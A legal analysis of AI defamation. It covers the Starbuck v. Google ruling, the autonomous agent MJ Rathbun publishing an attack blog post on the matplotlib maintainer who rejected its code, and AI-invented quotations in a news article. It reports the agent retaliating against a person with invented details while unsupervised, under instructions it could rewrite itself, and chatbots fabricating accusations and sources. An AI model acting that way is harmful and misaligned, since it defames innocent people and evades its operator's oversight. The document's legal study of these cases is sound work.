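In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24. Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure for the purposes of the motion, so he had to allege actual malice. He offered three kinds of support, which differ a good deal in strength.

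### The chatbot's confession

On September 9, 2025, in reply to a user's prompt, Gemini produced a statement that its falsehoods about Starbuck came from "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. If that were true, Starbuck would not need his letters to prove actual malice, because whoever engineered the bias would have known that the accusations were false.

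Google answered that manipulative prompting had produced the statement, but Adams declined to assume so. She considered it possible that Gemini could review its own design, had learned from doing so that engineers built it to defame people like Starbuck, and had reported this accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery. Clay Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, repeats her word and asks in his subtitle what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". Volokh had already addressed the supposed admissions when he wrote about the complaint in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). He calls them "red herrings" that are neither admissions by Google nor evidence of the facts.

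Volokh is surely right that the models' confessions deserve little weight as evidence. Research on models' reports about themselves gives little reason to believe them, and Starbuck's own complaint gives further reason for doubt. According to the complaint, Bard falsely stated in 2023 that Google had apologized to Starbuck. On August 14, 2025, Gemma retracted its claims of sexual abuse and in the same answer replaced them with invented claims of workplace mistreatment. Gemini put the number of people who had received falsehoods about Starbuck at "approximately 2,843,917", a figure it could not have worked out from its training. A language model continuing a conversation about its own wrongdoing will readily write a confession, because such conversations usually contain one in the text it learned from.

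Still, documents could confirm or refute the confession. If Google had engineered a bias against Starbuck, somebody would have written instructions, chosen training examples or discussed the plan in emails. If discovery turned up such a document, it would prove malice and Gemini's statement would add nothing. Without one, a jury seems unlikely to find clear and convincing proof in the chatbot's words.

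### The posts on X

The posts show that people at Google heard about a problem. The director who followed Starbuck on X had presumably seen the second post, and the employee's emails suggest that she passed his complaint on. Google would be in serious difficulty if the 2025 outputs had again linked him to Spencer.

At least among the 22, the complaints of 2023 and 2024 were about white supremacy and the death penalty, while the new statements were about rape, stalking and the Capitol riot. A person who knew that Bard had made false statements about Spencer had no particular reason to expect Gemma to make up a nanny. Adams allowed the posts as possible support because Google had combined Bard with Gemini, so the two might "share a defamatory design". That is at best an argument about a tendency, like the one that failed in the Walters case, though this tendency concerns one named man.

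### The letters

Starbuck's lawyers say that they served the letters through Google's registered agent and that Google's legal support team confirmed receipt. The first statement on Starbuck's list came two days after the second letter. Volokh singled out this part of the case, writing that continuing to publish after executives and lawyers had actual knowledge might be enough for actual malice, if Starbuck could prove it.

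Neither side gave the court the letters, so Adams did not know which falsehoods they described. She said it would be enough if the letters identified the same 22 statements and reached the people who police the models' outputs, and those people could have acted but did nothing. Google objected that Starbuck should have pleaded the letters' contents. Adams replied that Google hadn't attached the letters to its motion either, and was asking her to assume the worst about them.

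Her scenario is possible, but parts of it are improbable. A letter of August 12 could have described the shooting in the October 17 output only if a Google model had already produced that story. Starbuck's complaint dates no particular output between February 2024 and August 14, 2025. Perhaps the letters described accusations of sexual misconduct that later outputs repeated with new details, which would help him with some of the nine. The claim about the riot came up on August 15, 20, 21 and 27, so a letter that mentioned it would matter for all four. A plaintiff has to prove knowledge for each statement, so he might succeed on a few and fail on the rest.

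The lawsuit gave Google much better notice than the posts did. It listed 22 statements with dates, and Google's lawyers certainly read it. If Gemini told a stranger in 2026 that Starbuck had pleaded guilty over a shooting, Google could not claim that nobody knew the story was false. Starbuck would then need to show only that a responsible person had the chance to stop the statement and that a reader received it.

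Google also argued that notice to its lawyers was not notice to the people responsible for the outputs. Adams left that question for discovery. She added that inventing sources can support a finding of malice, which the parties had not argued. Google's models attributed a nonexistent article to a real Wall Street Journal reporter, but they could have done so without any employee knowing.

### How much the ruling depends on Delaware

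In Delaware a complaint survives if success is reasonably conceivable, a standard Adams described as closer to possibility than to the plausibility federal courts require. "The guidepost here is possibility," she wrote about the letters. The state's rules also let a plaintiff allege malice in general terms. Google cited Delaware decisions that seemed to favour dismissing weak libel suits early, but Adams traced that idea to federal cases and found no Delaware authority that raised the pleading standard for defamation. She also corrected Google's repeated claim that Starbuck had to plead malice by clear and convincing evidence, a standard that applies later, when he has to prove malice.

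*Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026), which summarizes a conversation about the decision between Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer, refers to Delaware's "unusually permissive pleading rules". A federal judge would probably have thrown out the theory of engineered bias, and might have insisted on seeing what the letters said. Project Veritas got past a federal motion to dismiss because of CNN's own earlier report, which was far more definite evidence than two letters of unknown content.

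Adams's ruling was narrower than the headlines suggested. She took no position on whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for its motion that it can. Google also did not ask her to dismiss under Section 230. She refused to consider Google's disclaimers because she had no evidence of their wording or which users saw them, and she distinguished the Walters decision largely because the Georgia judge had a full record. She also did not choose between Tennessee and Delaware law on damages. Google argued that Tennessee law does not presume damages, but she found Starbuck's account of his fear of attack sufficient under either state's law. Her decision appears to be the latest ruling in the case.

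Discovery would therefore have to establish what the letters said, who read them, what those readers did, and whether any of them could change what Gemma and Gemini produce. Evidence that an engineer received the riot claim, tested the model and added a block would probably defeat the defamation claim, even if the block failed. Evidence that a lawyer filed the letter under "influencers" and told nobody would leave open whether the lawyer's knowledge counts.

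### Who received the answer

Starbuck also has to identify people who read the statements. Google told the court that he had misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had failed "to name a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). In its motion, Google asked who had entered the prompts, whether the questions were leading, and whether the user wanted information or was just testing the system. In *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?* (Mind Matters, 2025), a hostile commentary, the lawyer Richard Stevens calls this the "Your fault for asking!" defence and objects that victims may never learn where and to whom a chatbot defamed them.

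Both sides have a point here. To give notice of what a chatbot says, someone has to question it, which is what Google complains about. But the answers Starbuck drew out himself are poor evidence of publication, because a statement made only to the plaintiff isn't published. He needs an answer that an ordinary user received after the notice, without his involvement, and he has few ways to find one because chats are private.

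The plaintiff describes two encounters that may involve people who saw the answers after the letters arrived. A woman asked him whether it was true that "all those women" had accused him, because a member of her mothers' group had looked him up on Google AI. A stranger believed, also from Google AI, that he had been at the riot. Both encounters took place in 2025, but he gives no exact dates, and Google pointed out that these people might have seen the answers before the letters arrived. Adams would not assume at this stage that they had. The plaintiff's lawyer conceded at the hearing that they would eventually need the people's names and testimony. Google's logs could be more useful, if it kept them.

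John Goldberg had predicted such difficulties in his reply to Volokh, which Volokh reprinted. Goldberg thinks a private individual has a strong claim if she can prove that an employer turned down her application after a chatbot invented something about her. Another private individual might hear from a friend that a certain question produces a defamatory answer about him, but not know whether any neighbour or co-worker has seen it. Goldberg expects him to struggle to prove causation and damages even if the company was clearly at fault. He adds that a prominent disclaimer is not a complete defence but may make judges and some juries doubt that the answer did any harm.

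A letter notifying the company can help the plaintiff prove fault and still leave nothing to recover. Goldberg also expects politics to help the industry. In 1995 "a whiff" of possible liability for internet providers was enough to move Congress toward Section 230, and a few large verdicts against AI companies might produce a similar immunity. Volokh worries about the harm from too much liability, but Goldberg thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little.

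His point about proof is persuasive for private plaintiffs who learn of a falsehood secondhand. It is weaker for someone as prominent as Starbuck. Fame makes fault harder to prove, but the strangers who stop him to ask about what they have read can serve as witnesses.

### Stopping the next answer

Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no authority that required him to do so. The question of whether Google could have fixed it will return if the case goes on, because nobody can fairly accuse a company of refusing to make a fix that it couldn't make.

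The simplest method is to block a name. Starbuck alleges that Meta eventually did this by removing his name from Meta AI's written answers. He says that when a voice feature became available on Instagram and Facebook in April 2025, it said he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct over January 6 and had "advanced Holocaust denialism". If his account is accurate, the block worked for written answers but did not remove the underlying tendency to make such claims, which continued in the voice feature. The block also removed accurate information about him from the written answers. A name block can also affect other people who share the name, so one that protected Jeffery Battle, the aerospace educator, could hide accurate information about Jeffrey Battle, the convicted terrorist.

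Volokh's filter is narrower, since it targets an assertion. In Starbuck's list, the claim that he was at the Capitol takes several forms, including a speech to protesters, a photograph in a doorway and a livestream from the area. A word search would miss some of these. A second language model that judges whether each answer places him at the riot would do better, but it would add a check to every answer about him. Even a perfect filter for this claim would have stopped only four of the 22 statements. To stop the other 18, the company would have to block a broader category, such as any accusation of wrongdoing against him.

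Blocking a broader category of answers suppresses more true information. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month about a senator. Of these, 100 repeat a false story that she took a bribe, and 300 correctly discuss her work on a bill against bribery.

| Filter | False answers that get through | Correct answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Her name near the word "bribe" | 5 | 240 |
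| A second model that looks for the accusation itself | 15 | 15 |

Most people would choose the second model. A company's lawyer might prefer the word search, because the senator can sue over the 15 answers but no user can sue over the 240.

Retraining changes the model itself, using examples in which it answers questions about the person correctly or declines to answer. It takes longer than adding a filter, and it can replace one falsehood with another. Google says it addressed Bard's errors in 2023. Its later models apparently dropped the claim about Richard Spencer and accused Starbuck of assault. A new model may also lose a correction that engineers made to the old one, unless someone tests each release against a list of past complaints.

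Researchers have also developed ways to edit a model directly, by locating the internal numbers that most affect one fact and adjusting them. This suits a stable error, such as the wrong birthplace for a politician, better than an invented accusation, for which there may be no single stored claim to correct. In Starbuck's complaint, for example, the accusers are called Caitlin, Jessica, Brittany, Heather and Emily, and their stories differ. One fictitious Rolling Stone article did recur on several days. That might mean that the model had a fixed association, or that the person asking had mentioned the article, which is one reason Google wants to see the prompts.

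Checking answers against sources fits these facts best. The accusations from Gemma and Gemini came with links, many of which were dead or led to pages with nothing about Starbuck. A program that opened each link and looked for his name would have caught many of these bad links before any user did, without knowing anything about his life. It would also protect people who have never complained. The method fails when a real page contains the accusation in another context, and the lawsuit has created many such pages. A careless summary of a news report on *Starbuck v. Google* could easily present the allegations he denies as facts.

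Gemma is harder to correct because Google also releases it for others to download and run on their own computers. A filter on Google's servers does not affect those copies, and a corrected version helps only if their owners install it. The July opinion does not address whether Google is still publishing what such a copy writes after a complaint.

### Knowing whether the fix worked

Chatbots vary their answers, so a company can't confirm a repair by asking its question once. If a false accusation appears in one answer out of 200, an employee who asks 100 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing it. The company would need about 600 answers without the accusation to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200, and that would test only one wording of the question. Riehl and Walters therefore learned little about what other people might see when they failed to reproduce the embezzlement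 story.

An honest mistake about whether a repair worked protects the company from a finding of actual malice. An employee who runs a modest test, sees no accusation and closes the complaint believes that the problem is gone. She may have been careless, but she has no serious doubts. Her carelessness could help a private plaintiff, who may need to prove only negligence, more than a senator, who must prove actual malice. Her belief is harder to maintain when a second letter arrives with a new screenshot. Meta received several such letters within a week, according to Starbuck, and each made it harder for anybody there to believe that the chatbot had stopped repeating the accusation.

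A company would take a greater risk by deciding never to test a repair than by never testing a model, because the letter has already given it the kind of suspicion that counted against the newspaper in *Harte-Hanks*.

### Complaints that are false

Notice gives the same power to people who want to hide the truth. In 1997 a federal appeals court refused to hold the internet provider AOL liable for a user's posts, even though the victim had complained. The court reasoned that a provider facing liability after each complaint would tend to remove whatever anyone objected to, true or false. An AI developer has a similar incentive, because it owes no damages for wrongly blocking a true statement about a politician but might owe a great deal for wrongly leaving up a false one. Copyright law lets a website sue someone who knowingly sends it a false takedown notice, and Volokh's system would need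 a similar remedy.

Volokh's limit on the duty to investigate reduces the danger. A company would have to act only when the program had made something up, which employees can often establish quickly. If a governor under indictment complained that a chatbot was lying about the indictment, employees could settle the matter by searching the court's docket. They couldn't use a docket to check a reputable newspaper's report based on unnamed sources, but Volokh would let the chatbot keep repeating that report accurately. A cautious company might block it anyway, and the governor would have removed an accurate report without proving anything.

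## Who is at fault when an autonomous agent or its user publishes the falsehood?

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then attacked him in a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. Unlike Robby Starbuck, who knew which company's models were producing the falsehoods, Shambaugh had nobody to write to, and several days passed before anybody admitted to running the agent.

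### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work unattended with tools such as a command line and a web browser. The operator gave it an isolated virtual machine and its own accounts, and told it to find bugs, submit fixes and "blog frequently" about the work. The blog was meant to save the operator from reading messages. When the agent reported that a maintainer had commented, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

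According to the statement, the operator did not tell the agent to attack Shambaugh and did not review the post before it appeared. When the agent passed on negative feedback, the operator wrote "you should act more professional". The operator has not explained why the agent ran for six more days after the post. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology that begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

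Just after denying any instruction to attack, the operator wrote in the statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing, but read literally, the line is an admission that the operator directed the agent's responses, and a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly question the operator about it under oath.

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the plain-English instructions that define an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file begins by telling the agent that the agent is important and "a scientific programming God". It then instructs the agent to have strong opinions, not to hedge, not to let humans or other AI systems intimidate it, and to champion free speech. The section called "The Only Real Rule" reads "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The file includes an instruction to check the context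 and search before asking for help, but none about accuracy when writing about people.

### Insults and facts

A court would have to decide which of the post's statements assert or imply facts that could be proved false before it considered anybody's state of mind. The post accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion can be libellous if it implies a fact that a plaintiff could prove false. A guess about somebody's motives usually doesn't imply such a fact, at least where readers can see that the writer is guessing. "He felt threatened" is a theory about Shambaugh that no document could refute.

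The invented details are a better basis for a claim. Shambaugh says that the agent's posts contained "obvious factual hallucinations". To support a claim, each of these would have to be damaging as well as false. A wrong date for one of his contributions would harm nobody, but a false statement that he had accepted worse code from a friend could seriously harm a maintainer.

Some of the unfair parts may be roughly true. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in every new contribution, and Shambaugh says he wrote up this task to give beginners a first project. A sentence saying that he refused the code because a machine submitted it would therefore be substantially accurate, though it would leave out the reasons. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having.

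Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the project's full discussion on GitHub. This is decent evidence that the post hurt him but weaker evidence of libel, since a reader who believed only the true facts could still agree that he should have accepted the agent's code. The rest of this analysis assumes that at least one invented detail was both false and damaging.

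### Three explanations

Shambaugh gave odds for three accounts of how the post came about, and the operator's legal position is different in each.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | What the operator knew before publication | Prospects of proving actual malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent researched, wrote and posted the attack by itself | 75% | Nothing about the post | Poor, unless the operator suspected what was coming |
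| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The order, and perhaps the draft | Fair, if the operator knew or suspected that details were invented |
| A person wrote it, or prompted for it in a chat, and posed as an agent | 5% | The whole text | The same as against any other author |

As evidence for the first explanation, Shambaugh notes that the code submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 continuous hours of activity. The agent also produced long posts back to back, faster than a person could have done the research. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests different writers. But nobody can verify an anonymous statement, and the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within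 two hours of the story going viral, which would be a motive, though Shambaugh thinks outsiders were probably responsible. For the third explanation, he cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

A public figure would lose a libel case on these odds, because they leave only a 25% chance that a person ordered, approved or wrote the post, and the case requires clear and convincing proof. If that standard means about 75%, the plaintiff needs evidence nine times as likely to exist if a person was behind the post as if the agent acted alone. The agent's message logs could provide it. A message telling the agent to "write something about this guy" would probably be enough. Complete logs with no message between the refusal and the post would nearly settle the matter in the operator's favor.

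Proving that the operator ordered the attack would not be enough, because the order shows ill will, while actual malice depends on what the operator believed about the truth of the statement. An operator who told the agent to write something harsh, read the result and believed it would have a defence. That defence would be weaker if the operator had asked for harsh details without supplying any, knowing that the program would have to find or invent them.

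The 75% also covers two possibilities. Either the operator wrote the combative instructions, or the agent had rewritten them, and OpenClaw's standard file contains an invitation to do so. The operator does not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. Shambaugh attributes the first possibility to "negligence / apathy", and in libel law negligence can support a private figure's claim. Neither possibility helps a public figure much in proving actual malice, because whoever wrote the lines was not thinking about Shambaugh.

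### Declining to look

The strongest argument that the operator personally acted with actual malice is that "dont ask me" was a decision not to know. Under *Harte-Hanks*, purposeful avoidance of the truth is a form of actual malice, and here the operator refused questions and let a program publish whatever it wrote.

The U.S. Supreme Court defined willful blindness more exactly in a 2011 patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The operator's replies come close to meeting the second requirement, but not the first, because the policy of not answering questions existed before there was any post about Shambaugh to be suspicious of. The Ohio newspaper in *Harte-Hanks* avoided one witness who could have settled one accusation, whereas the operator avoided dealing with messages of all kinds, including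 a great many about bug fixes, which looks more like laziness than fear of a particular answer.

The operator's fault would depend on what the agent had asked. The answer "you respond, dont ask me" would be careless at worst if the agent's message was "A maintainer closed my request. How should I respond?" But if the message was "I have found evidence that this maintainer is a hypocrite and will publish it tonight. Do you want to check it?", the operator would be refusing a chance to check a specific accusation against a named man. A jury could reasonably infer that the operator suspected the evidence was poor. The operator might reply that they trusted the agent's research, having told it that it was a programming god, and the jury would have to decide whether to believe that.

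Operators who read what their agents publish also take on a risk that others avoid, because someone who notices that one post is wrong about a person will find it harder to deny doubting the next. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could defame thousands of people. If that person reads none of the posts, they may be safer from a senator's lawsuit than a hobbyist who reads everything a single agent posts. The advantage *St. Amant* gives to ignorance is hard to defend here, because Justice White was protecting people who spoke in good faith about officials, and this operator would not be speaking about anyone in particular.

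The way an operator sets up the system can limit that reward. If an operator built the agent to hide its posts from them because earlier ones had been false, the design itself would be an act of avoidance. The MJ Rathbun operator spread the work over models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing, but the operator could still read the blog.

### The six days afterwards

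The operator knew about the post by the time of the message about negative feedback. They knew then that people objected, but that doesn't mean they knew a detail was false. Shambaugh's widely read public reply gave them much more information for judging the post's accuracy. They could also have checked the post against the public GitHub discussion.

Actual malice depends on the speaker's state of mind at publication, so learning afterward that a post was false normally doesn't prove it. Leaving the post online generally doesn't count as publishing it again, and the agent apparently published no further attacks during the six days. On this view, the six days show considerable indifference but add nothing to the case for actual malice.

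A different rule applies to someone who did not originally publish the statement. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a person who knows that defamatory matter is displayed on property they control, and who intentionally and unreasonably fails to remove it, can be liable for its continued publication. The rule comes from cases about walls and noticeboards, so a court would have to decide whether it also covers a blog. The operator's upload of the statement shows that they controlled the blog.

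Under these two rules, an operator can't comfortably argue both that the agent's post was their own publication and that they were a bystander. If the post counts as the operator's own publication, they published it on the first day, when they knew nothing. If they argue instead that the agent was the publisher, the rule about walls becomes relevant, and what they learned over the next six days starts to count.

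Shambaugh has complicated any claim about removal by asking GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record. The operator's lawyer would quote that request as evidence of consent, which is a defence to defamation, although Shambaugh made it after the six days and was asking for the account to stay, not for people to believe the post.

### Agency law

Calling the program an "agent" suggests agency law, the rules that decide when one person is legally responsible for what another does on their behalf. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), however, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. It is an instrument of the person who uses it.

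That answer helps Shambaugh prove publication. The operator told the program to blog, so a blog post is the operator's act, and it doesn't matter much that the program chose the subject. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, after the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistaken advice about fares. American statutes on electronic contracts also bind people to deals that their programs made without human review.

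Treating the AI agent as an instrument makes actual malice harder for the plaintiff to prove, because an instrument has no state of mind for the law to attribute to its user. The plaintiff would have to show that the operator knew the statement was false or doubted its truth.

If a court treated MJ Rathbun as an employee, most of the other requirements would be easy to meet. Employers are liable for what employees do within the scope of the job, and this agent's job was to get code accepted and to write about its dealings on GitHub. Its attack served both purposes, though poorly. The operator's one rule against being unpleasant wouldn't protect the operator, because an employer is generally liable even if the employee ignored an instruction. The plaintiff would still have to prove what the program itself knew.

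Agency law is more useful to a private figure because it also holds employers liable for their own carelessness in choosing or supervising staff. A court could apply the same rule to someone who runs a program. The operator could have read the 1,100-word post in about five minutes, and could have added one line to SOUL.md forbidding posts about named people without approval. Because these precautions take so little effort, "I did not review the blog post" is close to an admission of negligence.

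### The model companies, OpenClaw and the host

The companies whose models MJ Rathbun used have a stronger defense than OpenAI had against Walters. OpenAI sent its words to a human reader, whereas here a model returned text to a program on the operator's machine, and people saw it only because that program posted it. Shambaugh would also have to show which company's model wrote the post, and the operator had switched between several. No employee of these companies is known to have heard of the post before it appeared.

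Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?*, written early in the Walters case, says these companies would argue that hallucinations do not come from human choice and so cannot meet the requirement of knowledge or recklessness. That defence fits a first falsehood like this one, but not one that continues after a complaint.

Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when asked through their websites. If that is true, and a model's developer applied weaker rules to customers who connect through software, a private plaintiff could use the difference to argue that a safer design was available. But the difference would be very weak evidence that anybody doubted the truth of a sentence about matplotlib.

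The makers of OpenClaw wrote the standard SOUL.md, which tells an agent "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and invites it to edit its own instructions. That could support a product liability argument, since a file that a program can rewrite is a poor place to keep its only restraints. But libel requires a statement, and the makers made none about Shambaugh. According to Shambaugh, they had also released the software only a couple of weeks before, so they had little experience of how it would behave. Later makers of such software will know that agents sometimes attack people, but that is still general knowledge, of the kind that did not make OpenAI liable.

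GitHub, where the agent worked and published, has the simplest defence. Section 230 would protect it as the host of someone else's post, even after a complaint, as it protected AOL. The suit would therefore end before the court considered actual malice.

One weakness in that defence is that the content must come from another "information content provider", which the statute defines as a person or entity responsible at least in part for creating it. A program is neither a person nor an entity, so GitHub would have to point to the operator, who instructed the program and paid to run it. I expect a court would readily accept that, since it would be strange to give a host less protection for posts written by a machine than for posts written by a person.

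### Finding the operator

The question of fault matters only if Shambaugh can name a defendant. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and he has said that he found clues about where the operator lives but won't publish them because he doesn't want a witch hunt.

A plaintiff who doesn't know who libelled them can sue "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena companies that might know. For an ordinary anonymous blogger, the website hands over an email or network address, and an internet provider then matches it to a subscriber. An agent can leave more records. If its operator pays for models, the model companies may hold billing details, and the firm that rents out the virtual machine may hold more. But the plaintiff has to work out which companies to ask, and someone who runs the software at home, uses free models and signs up with disposable addresses might leave very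 few records.

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so courts don't automatically grant subpoenas to identify speakers. New Jersey's *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001) requires the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous speaker, quote the exact statements and produce evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the claim against the speaker's interest in staying anonymous. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court required enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment. Patrick Cahill, a town councilman, wanted the name of a blogger who had called him paranoid. He lost because no reasonable reader would have taken the blogger's remarks as fact.

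The Delaware justices exempted public figures from producing evidence of actual malice at this stage, because it is nearly impossible to show what somebody thought before knowing who they are. Without this exception, the actual malice rule would make anonymity a complete defence. The exception is just as necessary when the anonymous speaker is an agent's operator, because the evidence of what they knew is in their own message logs.

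Shambaugh's request to identify the operator would face the same objection as Cahill's. A judge would read the post, set aside the theories about Shambaugh's insecurity, and ask whether the rest could be libel. If not, the operator would stay anonymous.

A judge might also question whether an operator who says the agent chose every word can claim a speaker's right to anonymity. Denying authorship seems a poor reason to protect the operator less, since the court can't know whether the denial is true until it has seen the logs, and a person who uses an agent as a pen name may have good reasons for staying anonymous. A more practical problem is that many states allow only one year to sue for libel, and subpoenaing several companies in turn can use up much of it.

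### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

News coverage of the affair produced a second set of falsehoods. Ars Technica, a technology news site, quoted Shambaugh at some length, but he had never written or said the words. One of the false quotations had him warning that false content about somebody "can become part of a persistent public record". His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, so he guessed that the writers had asked a chatbot to fetch quotations or write the piece, and that it made some up when it couldn't open the page. Ars took the article down and admitted that AI had produced the quotations.

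A libel suit over the quotations attributed to Shambaugh would fail at once because they made him sound sensible and were close to what he thinks. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over quotations that he said a journalist had invented, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that even a deliberate change to someone's words is not a knowing falsehood unless it materially changes the meaning.

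Suppose the chatbot had made him say "I rejected it because I was afraid of being replaced." That would change the meaning and might well damage a maintainer's reputation. The writer's fault would depend on what she thought the program was doing. If she asked it to copy quotations from the page and believed it had, she was careless, since she could have opened the blog and searched for the sentence in under a minute. If she asked it to write an article with some good quotations in it, she had much less reason to think they were real. If the program told her it couldn't open the page and then supplied quotations from it, she had an obvious reason to doubt them and printed them anyway.

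The subject of the article makes her position a little worse. She was writing about MJ Rathbun, a program that had invented things about the same man, so a jury would find it hard to believe that the danger of AI fabrication never crossed her mind. It might still believe that she considered the agent unreliable but thought of her own tool as a search engine, which seems to be how many people think.

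### When distrust of the tool becomes doubt about the sentence

A reporter who copies a chatbot's accusation into an article is in much the same position as an editor who knows that one of her writers makes things up. Unlike the chatbot's developer, the reporter has read the accusation and must decide whether to publish it, so whatever she knows about the tool bears on that decision.

Under *St. Amant*, obvious reasons to doubt an informant are evidence of malice. Lambert advises publishers to vet AI output as they would any other source, which is good advice for avoiding negligence. As a test of actual malice, it is more forgiving than it sounds, because a publisher may rely on a poor source that she honestly trusts. Browning (2026), writing about AI-generated journalism, cites a Rutgers University survey in which 47% of Americans had a fair amount or a great deal of trust in AI. A reporter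 who says she believed a chatbot is therefore claiming a trust that many people share.

Her own experience with the tool is better evidence. Suppose she had earlier checked 20 accusations from the same chatbot and found that 8 were invented. If she prints the next one unchecked, she knows there is roughly a 40% chance it is false. That is short of "probably false", but it would be surprising if she had no serious doubts. A colleague who has used the chatbot only for recipes could print the same sentence without any. The experienced reporter is therefore more exposed to liability than the naive one, just as operators who read their agents' blogs are more exposed than those who don't.

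If Frederick Riehl had published the embezzlement story on AmmoLand.com before calling Alan Gottlieb, Walters could have sued him. Riehl testified about his early suspicions and the fictional answers he had received before. That testimony helped OpenAI, but in a suit against Riehl it would have been close to a complete proof of actual malice, and his chat log would have supported it.

A chat log shows what the user asked, what warnings appeared, whether the user followed the links, and whether they wrote "are you sure?" and published after an evasive answer. Plaintiffs rarely get such a record of a conversation between two people. The log can also protect a careful reporter. If it shows that she opened each source and that a real article contained the mistake, a plaintiff would have difficulty proving actual malice.

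Businesses that publish AI text are more often judged by the negligence standard, which is easier for plaintiffs to meet than actual malice, because the people they write about are usually private figures. If the owner of a roofing company posts a chatbot's comparison with a rival without reading it, and the page falsely says the rival lost its licence, the owner was probably negligent. If the rival turns out to be a public figure, the owner's motive of taking its customers isn't enough to prove actual malice.

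### People who ask for the falsehood

Someone who tells a chatbot to invent a scandal about a senator and posts the result as news is in the same position as a reporter who makes up a story. The program chose the words, but the user knows they have no source, even without reading them, because the user asked for an invented story. The MJ Rathbun operator, by contrast, asked for reports on coding and got an attack, so not reading it left the operator ignorant of what it said.

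Facebook pages that publish such stories in bulk are the most likely defendants. Starbird (2026), in *Lies for Clicks*, examined an October 2026 post from a page called "Blue Lightning Hoops". The post claimed that a famous basketball coach had dementia at 83, and quoted her sister. The quotation describes the coach as "far too young" for the disease, refers to "our daughter" as though a husband were speaking, and blames head injuries from football. Starbird, whose team at the University of Washington studies online talk about women's basketball, recognised the post as AI-generated content made to attract clicks.

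A story this improbable is one of the examples in *St. Amant*. Anyone at the page who read the quotation could hardly have believed it. If nobody read it, the prompt becomes the best evidence. An instruction such as "write a sad story about this coach with a quote from her family" would prove knowledge of falsity. A court might still doubt that a false report of illness damages a reputation, and the coach might do better with a privacy claim.

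In November, *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) reported on a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case that tests how the law treats AI-generated content. A coach who has to attack a publisher's reliance on a bad source has an older precedent. In 1963 the Saturday Evening Post accused Wally Butts, the University of Georgia's athletic director, of fixing a football game. Its source was an insurance salesman, on probation over bad cheques, who said a crossed telephone line had let him overhear Butts giving away plays. Nobody at the magazine looked at the salesman's notes or watched the film of the game. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award to Butts in 1967, and Chief Justice Earl Warren found that the evidence met the actual malice test.

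Warren could find the magazine's staff at fault without knowing whether they distrusted salesmen in general, because they had a very serious accusation from a man with an odd story and a criminal record, plenty of time, and simple ways to check. A coach suing over AI text could make the same argument against a person who read an accusation in a chatbot's answer and posted it without opening the links. The comparison fails for someone who posted the text unread, because the Post's editors knew what they were accusing Butts of.

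Users who merely pass on a chatbot's answer may also invoke Section 230, which protects users of online services as well as the companies that run them. In 2006 California's highest court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article in online discussion groups. A man who asks a chatbot about his councillor and posts the reply could likewise argue that he only shared what another provider had created. The defence works only if the AI company counts as the creator, which the company would deny if it were sued. It would not help a man whose prompt asked for the accusation, because he helped to create it.

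## How does the public-figure rule change what a victim must prove?

Wally Butts had to meet the actual malice test because he was famous. A coach unknown outside his town could win today by showing that the magazine was careless. The same distinction applies to people defamed by AI systems, so a court's decision about whether the victim is a public figure can affect the outcome more than anything the AI company did.

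### Two reasons for treating public figures differently

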